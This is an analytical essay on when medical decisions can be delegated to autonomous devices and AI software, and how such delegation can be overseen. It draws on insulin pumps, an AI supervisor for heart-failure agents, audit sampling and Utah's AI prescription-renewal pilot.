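The FDA is considering the harm done when software that decides whether patients need more urgent care sends too many of them, as well as too few. Fall alarms have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 people wear one, and each sets it off by mistake once a month. If the alarm calls an ambulance every time, crews make 1,000 unnecessary trips a month. If it first gives the wearer 30 seconds to cancel, and 95% of these false alarms are cancelled, crews make 50, while someone who is unconscious waits only 30 seconds longer.

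The two axes are useful for deciding how much evidence a maker should provide, but less so for deciding whether to delegate, because neither measures the harm of waiting. For example, a clot-dissolving drug given for a stroke can cause fatal bleeding in the brain if the diagnosis is wrong, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits for it. The paper doesn't cover ordinary implanted defibrillators because they don't use generative AI. They would fall in the riskiest corner, since they act fully autonomously and the consequences are severe. That would be a good reason to demand excellent trials, but not to ban the devices.

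In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) interprets the axes as the probability and severity of harm, which device makers already estimate under an international standard. In her view, harm becomes more likely as a function becomes more autonomous, because there is less oversight. This is true only when reviewers catch more errors than they introduce.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA also hasn't said how much scrutiny each part of the grid would require, or how the grid corresponds to the existing classes of medical device.

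### Schemes that rank tasks by risk

Other guidance is no clearer. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) found in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* that Singapore's guidelines on AI in healthcare don't explain when full automation is appropriate. Their paper recommends more automation only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* likewise finds that existing frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should change as software becomes more autonomous.

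Several groups of clinicians and researchers have ranked individual tasks. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, propose four levels of risk for heart-failure care. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, propose three for kidney disease. Pan and colleagues propose four tiers for generative AI in any specialty, and Abdelqader and colleagues sort clinical AI into traffic-light categories.

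| Scheme | Lightest oversight | Changing a patient's drugs | Tightest control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart failure | Flagging a missing follow-up appointment | A clinician approves every new drug and change of dose | Emergencies such as sudden fluid in the lungs |
| Kidney disease | Watching laboratory results, drafting documents | A clinician confirms each adjustment | Starting or stopping drugs that suppress the immune system |
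| Generative AI | Scheduling follow-up under fixed rules | Software flags problems or drafts options for a clinician | Final diagnosis, chemotherapy doses, choice of treatment, withholding urgent care |
| Traffic light | Drafting patient leaflets, with ordinary professional review | No autonomous prescribing without formal evidence and governance | Autonomous diagnosis, unsupervised triage |

These proposals rest on reasoning, and nobody has yet shown that following any of them makes patients safer. But they largely agree, and their caution about drugs is well founded. For example, Zhu and colleagues say software shouldn't recommend a higher dose of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists without recent tests of potassium and kidney function. These heart-failure drugs can raise potassium in the blood to a dangerous level, and the patient usually can't feel the rise or see it on her blood-pressure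 monitor.

Zhu and colleagues would also change a task's ranking to suit the patient, as would Pan and colleagues. Booking a follow-up visit is normally low-risk, but Zhu and colleagues would rank it higher if the patient had severe symptoms or recent low blood pressure. The same reasoning applies to delegation in general. A device could be allowed to adjust a drug while a patient is stable and automatically lose that permission when she goes into hospital.

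The schemes' treatment of urgency is harder to accept. Urgency favours a clinician when one is already there, but it favours delegation when no clinician could act in time. Pan and colleagues count time pressure as a reason to keep a task with a physician. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* puts direct interventions and time-critical actions together in its highest risk tier, because an error there may do immediate harm. That worry is reasonable in an intensive care unit, where a doctor is a few steps away and software might save only seconds, but it doesn't apply to a man who collapses alone in his kitchen.

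### Why insulin pumps are a counterexample

Some changes of drug dose can reasonably be made without a clinician's approval, even when the drug is as dangerous as insulin. A closed-loop insulin pump can adjust delivery 288 times a day. At one minute each, approving those adjustments would take a clinician nearly five hours a day for a single patient. In the trial by Brown and colleagues, patients using such a pump did better than the comparison group.

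Defenders of these schemes could reply that the schemes were written for software based on language models, and an insulin pump's dosing algorithm is not. That is fair, and it suggests that the type of software matters more than whether the task involves a drug. They could also say that a clinician still controls the drug by choosing the pump's settings. That is also true, but it means that "adjusting a drug" covers two different decisions. Changing the correction factor affects every later dose, so it deserves a clinician's attention. Each five-minute adjustment is small, and the sensor soon shows its effect.

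A heart-failure drug that raises potassium differs from insulin on nearly every criterion. The patient has no sensor for high potassium, which is the main danger, the effect takes days or weeks to appear, and she gains little from getting the new dose tonight instead of tomorrow. A rule that treats the two drugs alike will be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Abdelqader and colleagues handle this best, because they allow autonomous prescribing where formal evidence, governance and accountability support it.

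Thongprayoon and colleagues propose a useful safeguard for cases in between. They would write some limits into fixed code that a language model can't override, such as a ban on prescribing potassium when a patient's level is already above 5.5 milliequivalents per litre. Fixed limits narrow the range of actions, but they protect only against dangers that somebody anticipated.

### Verdicts on ten decisions

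The table shows how the eight criteria apply to ten decisions. Each verdict is for a device that has done well in trials with similar patients and has a safe fallback, and for a patient who has agreed to its use. If any of these conditions is not met, the verdict should be stricter.

| Decision | In favour of delegation | Against delegation | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting insulin | Frequent small doses; quick feedback | A faulty sensor can mislead the pump for hours | Delegate, with dose limits and alarms |
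| Shocking a heart rhythm | Seconds matter; very few possible actions | A needless shock hurts, and nobody can undo it | Delegate, with cautious settings, unless the patient has refused shocks |
| Calling an ambulance after a fall | The wearer may be unconscious; a call can do little direct harm | False alarms waste crews' time | Delegate, after a short chance to cancel |
| Adjusting home oxygen | Needs change within minutes; flow is easy to change back | Oximeters are less accurate for some patients | Delegate within a narrow range, after checking the oximeter |
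| Renewing a blood-pressure drug | The patient already takes it; narrow choice | Rarely urgent; her health may have changed | Delegate for stable patients with recent normal tests |
| Raising its dose | Home readings are useful; small steps are usually reversible | Slow feedback; possible falls or kidney problems | Delegate only steps in a plan that the clinician and patient have agreed, with required tests |
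| Starting a new drug | Guidelines may point clearly to one choice | Depends on the diagnosis, other drugs and preferences; first doses can cause allergic reactions | Keep with a clinician; test narrow exceptions in trials |
| Stopping an anticoagulant | Another dose could worsen a bleed | Stopping can cause a stroke, with no warning | Delegate a short pause for listed symptoms, but not a lasting stop |
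| Changing stimulation that affects mood | Fast relief for some patients | No agreed target; the change may alter the patient's judgement | Delegate only within a range she has tried and approved |
| Withdrawing life-sustaining therapy | Almost nothing | Death is irreversible; the decision depends on the patient's values | Never delegate |

Software could be allowed to prescribe new drugs in narrow exceptions, such as antibiotics for confirmed strep throat. The test result is fairly clear, the course is short, and few patients would disagree about the aim. The software would still need reliable information about the patient's allergies and other drugs. Choosing a first antidepressant is much less suitable for delegation, because the diagnosis depends on a conversation and patients differ over which side effects they can tolerate.

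Withdrawing life-sustaining therapy is clearly a decision that should not be delegated to software. A ventilator can usually continue for a few hours while the doctors talk to the family, so the harm from waiting (W) is small, while the harm from a wrong decision (H) is a patient's death. A prediction that a patient has a 2% chance of survival may help the family, but it doesn't show whether she would want to take that chance.

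### Home oxygen

People with serious lung disease often breathe extra oxygen at home through a tube under the nose. Many use a fixed flow, although they need more when climbing stairs than when watching television. Too little oxygen can damage the heart and brain, but in some lung diseases too much can make carbon dioxide build up in the blood, so just turning up the flow isn't safe. A controller could adjust the flow every few seconds, which neither a nurse nor the patient could do all day.

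Adjusting a patient's oxygen supply is suited to delegation because it is urgent, reversible and limited to a narrow range of actions. The difficulty is that the controller can't tell when its oximeter reads too high.

A minimum flow limits the harm from a badly wrong oximeter reading. If a clinician lets the controller set the flow anywhere from 1 to 3 litres a minute, the patient still gets at least 1 litre a minute. The clinic should also check the oximeter before turning the controller on, and again if the patient becomes breathless while the reading looks normal.

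The controller could also hide that she is getting worse. If she develops an infection, it may raise her average flow from 1.5 to 2.5 litres a minute over three days and keep her oxygen readings steady. With a fixed flow, her readings would have fallen. The controller should therefore alert the clinic when her need for oxygen rises, even if it is still meeting that need.

### Stopping an anticoagulant

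An anticoagulant makes blood less likely to clot. Many people with atrial fibrillation take one to prevent strokes, although it raises their risk of bleeding. Suppose an app asks a patient about bleeding every morning, and one day she reports black stools, a possible sign of bleeding in the gut. Another tablet could make any bleeding worse, but without the drug a clot could form.

The answer depends heavily on how long she stops taking the drug. Suppose it lowers her risk of stroke from 5% a year to 2%, spread evenly over the year (all the numbers here are invented). Missing one day would then cause about one extra stroke per 12,000 patients, and missing a year would cause one per 33. If one more tablet would cause a serious bleed in 1 in 200 patients with black stools, telling 12,000 of them to skip a day would prevent 60 serious bleeds and cause about one stroke.

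An app could therefore reasonably tell her to skip the next tablet and get medical help the same day, but it shouldn't decide to end the treatment. A patient who has wrongly stopped an anticoagulant may feel well for months, so neither she nor the app would detect the mistake until she had a stroke. Patients also differ in whether they fear a stroke or a bleed more, and she should discuss that with a clinician when there is time.

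Letting the app pause the drug is safe only if somebody ends the pause. If the app sends a message on Friday evening and the clinic reads it on Tuesday, the patient misses four tablets instead of one. The app should contact an on-call clinician who can decide that day, and keep trying until one replies. The one-day calculation also doesn't hold for someone with a mechanical heart valve or a recent clot, who may be in much more danger without the drug. The plan should refer them to a clinician before they skip a dose.

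### Stimulation that affects mood

Some brain stimulators are meant to relieve severe depression, and stimulation for Parkinson's disease can change a patient's mood as a side effect. In either case, the device could alter the judgement of the patient, who is the person best placed to notice a mistake. Suppose the device raises the current and the patient becomes elated, sleeps three hours a night and spends her savings. Her sister thinks the adjustment was a disaster, but the patient reports that she has never felt better.

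There is also no normal level of happiness for the device to aim for. A glucose reading of 45 mg/dL is bad for everyone, but people reasonably differ over how calm, cheerful or energetic they want to be. An electrical signal that tends to accompany low mood doesn't show whether a person is depressed or grieving a death, and many grieving people would not want a machine to cheer them up.

Requiring a clinician to approve every change could also do harm. If a patient's depression sometimes becomes suicidal within hours, a device that responds to early signs might save her life while her psychiatrist is asleep. This argument depends on whether those signs predict a crisis in her case, which the clinic would have to test over weeks or months.

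The patient and her clinician could reasonably try a range of settings together and approve only those at which she still feels like herself. The device could change settings freely within that range and return to a familiar one if her symptoms changed suddenly. Going beyond the range would require a conversation with her clinician. She could also name someone who knows her well, such as her sister, for the clinic to ask about any change. Her sister shouldn't choose her mood, but she may notice the sleepless nights and the spending before the patient sees anything wrong.

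## How can oversight be meaningful when nobody checks each decision?

People who delegate a decision to a device can still limit or withdraw its authority, but to do that well they need to be able to tell when something is wrong. Nobody can inspect each of the 288 adjustments that an insulin pump may make in a day, so people have to oversee such a device by checking its settings, records and effects on patients.

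### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where diplomats and campaigners used it for years without agreeing on a definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), and also applied it to self-driving cars. It has two conditions:

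- *Tracking.* The system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- *Tracing.* The system's acts trace back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

An insulin pump meets the tracking condition when its user starts Exercise mode before a run and the pump raises its glucose target. The same pump partly fails the condition during pregnancy if the user and her doctor want a lower target and can get one only by leaving the pump in Sleep mode, which turns off automatic boluses.

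A defibrillator meets the tracing condition if the cardiologist who chose its settings can explain them and expects to answer for a needless shock. It does not meet the condition if the patient has moved twice, the device still has its factory settings, and nobody at the new clinic has looked at them. The same person has to understand the device and answer for it, so an engineer who understands the algorithm and a manager who takes responsibility for it are not enough.

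Neither condition requires anyone to approve each act. A well-programmed defibrillator can meet both, even though nobody approves its shocks. Approval doesn't guarantee either condition. A doctor who signs sixty renewals without opening the records has approved them all, but her signature doesn't make the software respond to anything about the patients.

The weak point of the definition is the word "relevant", which leaves open whose reasons count. Dosing software that an insurer has tuned to favour the cheapest insulin responds well to the insurer's reasons. Anyone who applies the definition has to decide whose reasons are relevant, and in medicine the patient's should normally come first.

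### What an overseer needs

Two abstract conditions are hard to check in a clinic, so it helps to turn them into requirements for whoever oversees the device, such as a nurse responsible for dosing software for 400 patients.

- *Information.* She can see what the software did, what it left unchanged, and something about the patients that the software doesn't know.
- *Competence.* She knows how the software decides and how it tends to fail, and she still works out some doses herself.
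- *Time.* If it takes six minutes to look through one patient's month, 400 patients take 40 hours. An employer who gives her two hours a week has decided that she will look at about a fifth of them.
- *Authority to stop the device.* She can pause the software for one patient or for all of them without finding a manager first, and the patients know what dose to take in the meantime.
- *No penalty for using it.* A pause that she made in good faith doesn't count against her if it turns out to be needless. A clinic that ranks its nurses by how rarely they pause the software has in effect taken the authority back.

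The clinic could test much of this by adding a few simulated patients with known dosing errors to the nurse's list each month and counting how many she finds. Without such a test, if she hasn't stopped the software in two years, the clinic may not know whether the software works well or she is missing its faults.

### Green's criticism of oversight duties

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them, which fits the evidence on clinicians who review automated decisions. He also concluded that the policies therefore legitimise bad systems. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm, point to the person overseeing it, and blame that person when something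 goes wrong.

The same could happen in a hospital. Suppose the hospital buys a sepsis alarm that misses two thirds of cases, then tells worried staff that a clinician always makes the final decision. When the alarm misses a case, the clinician has no alert to respond to, but her presence makes the purchase look safe.

Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they use it. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence.

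One could reply that Green was writing about decisions such as bail and welfare benefits, where an official nominally has the last word, while a device that acts alone has no such official to hide behind. But a maker can use "continuous monitoring" or "physician oversight" to reassure people in much the same way. If a device would be too dangerous without its overseer, then the overseer is one of its safety features, and the maker should have to test her performance as it tests the battery. That makes Green's criticism a reason to demand proof of oversight, and a weak reason to do without it. (The EU has made human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems, so the problem isn't confined to the policies he studied.)

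### Limits set in advance and escalation

A limit on the device applies at the moment of each decision, even when nobody is watching. But it reflects only what people knew when they set it. If a clinician enters a maximum insulin dose in January and the patient loses 15 kilos by June, the old maximum may no longer protect her. A limit therefore needs an expiry date and someone responsible for it. After six months, say, the software could keep giving the current dose but not raise it until the clinician has confirmed the maximum.

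Escalation brings in a person when the device classifies a case as beyond its authority. A clinic that oversees the device should count the cases it wrongly kept as well as those it escalated. Suppose the device escalates 50 of 1,000 cases, and 40 of those 50 needed a person. Its record looks good if the clinic counts only escalated cases, but if 19 of the 950 cases it kept also needed a person, it escalated only 40 of the 59 that did, or about two thirds. The clinic can find the other 19 only by reviewing cases that the device did not escalate.

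### How many decisions to audit

Auditing a sample of a device's past decisions can provide meaningful oversight without checking every one. Ideally, reviewers work out their own answer in each sampled case before they see what the device did. But a small sample can easily miss rare errors.

The formula for rare harms in trials also applies to checking a sample of a device's decisions. If reviewers check 250 decisions and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 12 in every 1,000 (the usual 95% bound).

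Auditors can also start with the fault rate they want to detect and work out how many decisions to sample. If a fault affects 1 decision in 1,000, the chance that a random sample of n decisions includes at least one affected decision is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Decisions reviewed | Chance of including a 1-in-1,000 fault | Highest error rate still plausible if reviewers find none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.0% |
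| 250 | 22% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 95% | 0.1% |

If reviewers sample a tenth of all decisions, the device will have made about 30,000 by the time they have checked 2,995. The fault will have affected about 30 patients, and the reviewers will probably have seen only three of them. These figures assume that reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they recognise it half the time, they need to check about 5,990 decisions, and the device will have made about 60,000 by then.

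Reviewers can find faulty decisions much more easily by sampling where they expect them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 decisions is faulty, and half of the faulty ones concern patients who have just left hospital, who account for 5% of all decisions. The fault rate among these patients is then 1 in 100, and a sample of 100 of their decisions has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty one. The clinic still needs some random sampling, because it may be wrong about where the faults are.

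### Monitoring outcomes

An audit can miss an error that looks reasonable in the records. Outcome monitoring instead tracks what happens to patients, including how many have severe low glucose or go to hospital with a bleed.

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* warns that conventional surveillance relies on separate, reportable incidents, but clinical AI may get worse gradually as patients, data and working routines change. It recommends deciding in advance how to detect such a decline, how often to report, and how to respond. It also recommends separate results for different patient groups.

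A bad update is easier to detect with records from more patients. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients using a dosing app who normally have a total of 4 severe lows a month, and a bad update raises the average to 6. If the clinic investigates any month with 9 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of normal months, but only about a 15% chance of noticing the bad update in a given month. A company that pooled records from 20,000 users would normally expect 80 severe lows a month and would get about 120 after the update. If it investigated at 99 or more, it would have about the same rate of false alarms and a 98% chance of noticing the update within the month. Clinics should therefore share their data, since each one alone may see nothing unusual.

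Outcome monitoring detects errors late when the harm takes time to appear, as when a device wrongly stops an anticoagulant, so reviewers still need to check such decisions directly.

### A second AI as supervisor

A second AI could check every decision, which no human auditor could afford to do. The US government is paying for an attempt. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* describes a programme to build AI agents for heart disease that can adjust appointments, medications, diet and exercise by themselves, along with an AI "overseer" to monitor them in clinical use. (ARPA-H, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, funds ambitious medical research.)

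The programme has a budget of $62.7 million over four years. According to ARPA-H, three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc, will each build an agent for patients with heart failure and must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months. UpDoc plans to check each action its agent proposes against clinicians' rules before the agent carries it out. Stanford University will build the supervisor, which is meant to work for any disease. The supervisor will filter for unusual cases, screen them against rules, then use an AI agent to investigate in depth and give reasons that people can inspect.

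The later stages use more computing power, so presumably they check only what the earlier ones pass on. In that case, they can't catch a dangerous decision that the first filter misses. If the first filter passes on 70% of the dangerous decisions and the later stages catch 90% of those, the supervisor catches 63% overall. The first filter could easily miss a dose that is wrong for this patient but ordinary for most people.

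The supervisor may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and the supervisor catches 90% of errors when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, leaving two. But suppose 10 of the 20 come from a source that both systems rely on, such as an out-of-date list of the patient's drugs. The supervisor catches none of those 10 and 9 of the others, so 11 errors remain. Buying the two systems from different companies doesn't prevent this, because both might use the same language model or have been trained on similar data. It would help more to give the supervisor information that the agent lacks, such as pharmacy records or a direct answer from the patient.

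Somebody also has to check the supervisor. ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the technology independently, and Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, plans trials that include "shadow mode", in which software makes decisions that nobody carries out. Those checks are valuable, but the supervisor is meant to keep running long after the programme ends. Health systems will then need to keep testing it with known errors and have people audit a sample of the decisions it passed. Adding a third AI to watch the second wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI can't be accountable to a patient for what it missed. The tracing condition still requires a person who understands the supervisor's weaknesses and can shut down the agent.

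### Utah's plan to withdraw review by stages

In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, the state and a telehealth company, Doctronic, agreed in writing when physicians would stop checking each decision. The maker of a connected dosing device meant to act alone would also have to settle when that checking should end. The pilot involves no sensor or closed loop, so it can't show how well a device responds to a patient's body.

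Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise a prescription renewal. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic's AI as long as the company kept to the terms of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, and patients kept their right to sue.

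The waiver also protects a physician whose name appears on a renewal, if that was her only part in it and she had no direct contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents the named physician as an "accountable practitioner" behind every order. A name on a prescription meets the tracing condition only if she understands how the system decides and can change it. She seems to have little accountability if the licensing division has agreed not to discipline her for this role.

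The original drug list included vitamins, antihistamines, ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen, antidepressants, contraceptives and anticoagulants. It excluded opioids and other controlled drugs. The AI may not start a drug or change a dose.

A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about her symptoms, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. The software compares her answers with a national database of prescriptions. If it finds conflicting information or a case outside its guidelines, it must refer the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point. Doctronic also uses a language model to review every conversation, but that model might make the same errors as the software it reviews, which is also a concern with ADVOCATE's supervisor.

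The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals, monthly |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review all of them. If each of the 1,000 patients has one renewal and a fault affects 1 renewal in 1,000, a full review has a 63% chance of including at least one affected renewal, compared with 9.5% for a 10% sample.

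Utah has since tightened the rule for leaving phase one. Originally, 250 cases of any kind were enough, so a run of renewals for cholesterol tablets could have ended advance review for anticoagulants too. Now each group of medications needs 250 renewals of its own, and the state still has to approve the move.

### What the May 2026 figures show

Doctronic had little direct evidence before the launch. Its proposal cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But planning treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether somebody should stay on a drug.

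The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest. Physicians agreed with 91% of its recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. After a second physician reviewed that 9%, at least one physician had accepted 97% of the recommendations. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

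For 1,000 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

- The AI recommends 720 renewals. The first physician accepts 655, the second accepts another 43, and 22 remain in doubt.
- The AI escalates 280 requests, 87 of them needlessly.

The 97% figure is flattering because second physicians reviewed only the recommendations that the first physicians had doubted. The first physicians doubted 9% of all recommendations, and both physicians doubted 3%. If the second physicians had reviewed every case and also doubted 9%, they would have questioned another 6% that the first had accepted. Both physicians would then have accepted only 85%.

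Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a patient's fainting, the physician might not know about it either, and the two would agree. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That suggests the AI's judgements are fairly ordinary, but it doesn't show that they are safe. The state could learn more by phoning a random sample of patients or comparing the AI's decisions with their full medical records.

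The needless escalations matter too, because they make patients wait longer for their drugs. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. In the data sheet published with the results, the state had said that it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no rush to reduce it. The state is right to wait, because loosening the escalation rules would change the system that the physicians had just tested.

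### The dispute over the pilot

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it launched. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, and that people who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the plan, patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals, and a physician was approving every renewal in phase one. Officials kept the power to change or cancel the pilot and invited the board to examine its data.

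Phase-one review is a good answer to the charge that patients were in danger in April, but not to the objection to the later phases, when that review ends. The American College of Physicians (2026) focused on those phases in a June letter to the board. It argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to work independently, and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe, effective and fair. It also wanted researchers to check whether the AI misses important problems or serves some groups of patients worse.

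The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record. It notes that ordinary renewals are often hasty too. Covering doctors work through queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from their own records. By one estimate, 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude the people who most need the service. The memo therefore recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and document why they decline.

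The comparison with ordinary care is fair, but the memo also relies on two safeguards that are weaker than they look. The first is phase-one review, which the pilot is meant to phase out. The second is the exclusion of drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the drug list includes spironolactone, a heart-failure drug that can raise potassium to a dangerous level, and the memo itself calls for blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

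The memo's other proposals are more convincing. Before renewing an anticoagulant, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, planned procedures and new drugs that interact with it, and would refer the case to a physician if the patient reported any of these. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and a physician would see the patient at about day 90. These limits are set in advance and would still apply after phase one.

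Outside criticism seems to have improved the pilot. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) objected that nobody planned an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one and formed a working group with the medical board. It has also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (a barbiturate in some headache pills) and flecainide (a drug for abnormal heart rhythms).

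About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had left most outcome measures for later phases. The pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on it seven months into the partnership. Its first term ran to October 2026, and the state said in its published answers that it would have to decide whether to continue the pilot. In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the programme.

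By then Utah had approved three more clinical pilots. One lets software from Nolla Health choose among eight acne creams and gels for patients who have no existing prescription. Nolla met the medical board before it got approval. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, in weekly checks. They then review at least 10% a month. A physician chosen by the board will oversee these reviews.

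For pilots of this kind, the state requires at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI before advance review can end. Doctronic would fail that test at 91% or pass it at 97%, depending on which physicians' agreement counts, so the state needs to specify this. The number of cases reviewed should also depend on the drug. If reviewers find no serious errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be 3%, which may be tolerable for creams whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling. After 250 renewals with no serious errors, the rate could still be 1.2%, which is too high for an anticoagulant. For such a drug, the state should require thousands of error-free renewals before it lets physicians stop checking in advance.

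## What should patients know, and what should they control?

A patient who starts on an automated insulin pump agrees to it once, and the pump then makes about 105,000 dosing decisions a year. This standing consent covers a class of decisions before anyone knows what they will be. Surgical consent works partly this way, since patients don't approve each cut. But an operation is over in hours, while a pump keeps dosing for years, during which the patient may gain weight, change jobs or become pregnant.

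Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (2020), and 74% raised informed consent as a concern. One wondered whether patients can fully consent to automatic changes when it is "almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point". If every change needed its own consent, nobody could consent to an insulin pump either. It makes more sense to treat the patient as consenting to a range of actions. She can agree that a pump may give correction doses, up to a stated maximum, whenever it predicts high glucose. That consent covers a correction while she is asleep, but not a dose above the maximum or a new kind of dose that the maker adds later.

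### What the patient needs to understand

She doesn't have to follow the algorithm's calculations, but her consent is valid only if she understands five things:

- *What the device may do.* This includes the treatment it may withhold. Someone with a defibrillator should know that it may let a fast rhythm continue for several seconds before it responds.
- *How it fails.* She should know which failures set off an alarm, which don't, and what she might feel in each case.
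- *How to stop it.* She also has to know what to do next, because someone who turns off her pump still needs insulin.
- *Who sees the data.* The clinic, the maker and perhaps an insurer may hold her readings. If nobody watches them live, she should know that too, or she may wait for a call that never comes.
- *What may change.* The maker may alter the software after she agrees, or stop supporting it.

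The data are the hardest part to explain, because what they reveal can change. Researchers in the interviews raised privacy more often than any other concern (91%), and one asked whether brain recordings might be used as evidence in lawsuits. Others thought the recordings reveal little about a person today but could reveal more as neuroscience advances. A patient can't foresee what her stored recordings will reveal in ten years, which is a good reason to limit how long anyone keeps them.

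A signed consent form is weak evidence that a patient understands her device. A nurse could instead ask her, "Your pump shows 180 but you feel shaky and sweaty. What do you do?" If she would trust the pump, she isn't ready to take it home.

Patients need to feel able to refuse, as well as understand what they are agreeing to. Researchers told Muñoz and colleagues that some patients have no other helpful treatment, and that the doctor who treats them may also be running the trial. In such a trial, someone other than the patient's own doctor could obtain consent. That person should also tell the patient who will pay for a new battery once the trial ends, since insurers may refuse to.

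Clinics should ask for consent again when a patient who accepted the old arrangement might reasonably refuse the new one. An update that lets a pump give automatic boluses for the first time meets that test. A pregnancy or a terminal diagnosis may also meet it, even though the device hasn't changed. A yearly conversation would catch slower changes. A repair to a crashing app doesn't meet the test, and asking about every bug fix would do more harm than good because patients would soon learn to tap "agree" without reading.

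### The iLet, a pump with almost no settings

The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared for people with type 1 diabetes aged six and over, starts dosing once the user enters her body weight. It doesn't need the basal rates, correction factor or carbohydrate ratio that other pumps do. In its main trial, the usual glucose target was 120 mg/dL, and the user could change it only to 110 or 130. When she announced a meal, the pump immediately gave about 75% of the insulin it estimated she would need. She couldn't change that dose or give herself an extra one through the pump, and her clinician couldn't adjust the doses either.

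*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports on 326 people aged 6 to 79. For 13 weeks, 219 used the iLet bionic pancreas, while 107 kept their own method of insulin delivery and used a glucose sensor. HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% without it. The iLet group also spent 11 percentage points more time in the target glucose range. This is a strong result because 30% of the comparison group already used another closed-loop pump.

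The results for severe low glucose are much less clear. Ten iLet users had one episode each (17.7 episodes per 100 person-years), while two people in the comparison group had three between them (10.8 per 100 person-years). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.39), but the trial doesn't rule out a real increase. The true rate among iLet users could be anywhere from less than half to about nine times the comparison group's, based on a rough calculation from the counts.

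Later evidence adds little. According to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference review, 90 people from the comparison group switched to the iLet for another 13 weeks, and one adult had all four of the group's severe lows, two before the switch and two after. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* pooled four studies, but all lasted 13 weeks and appear to come from the same trial programme. Patients considering the iLet should therefore hear that it probably lowers average glucose, but that its effect on severe lows is uncertain.

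Two children still had long periods of high glucose when the iLet was giving the most insulin its algorithm allows, so they received prescriptions for a separate long-acting insulin. Nineteen users (9%) stopped using the iLet before the trial ended.

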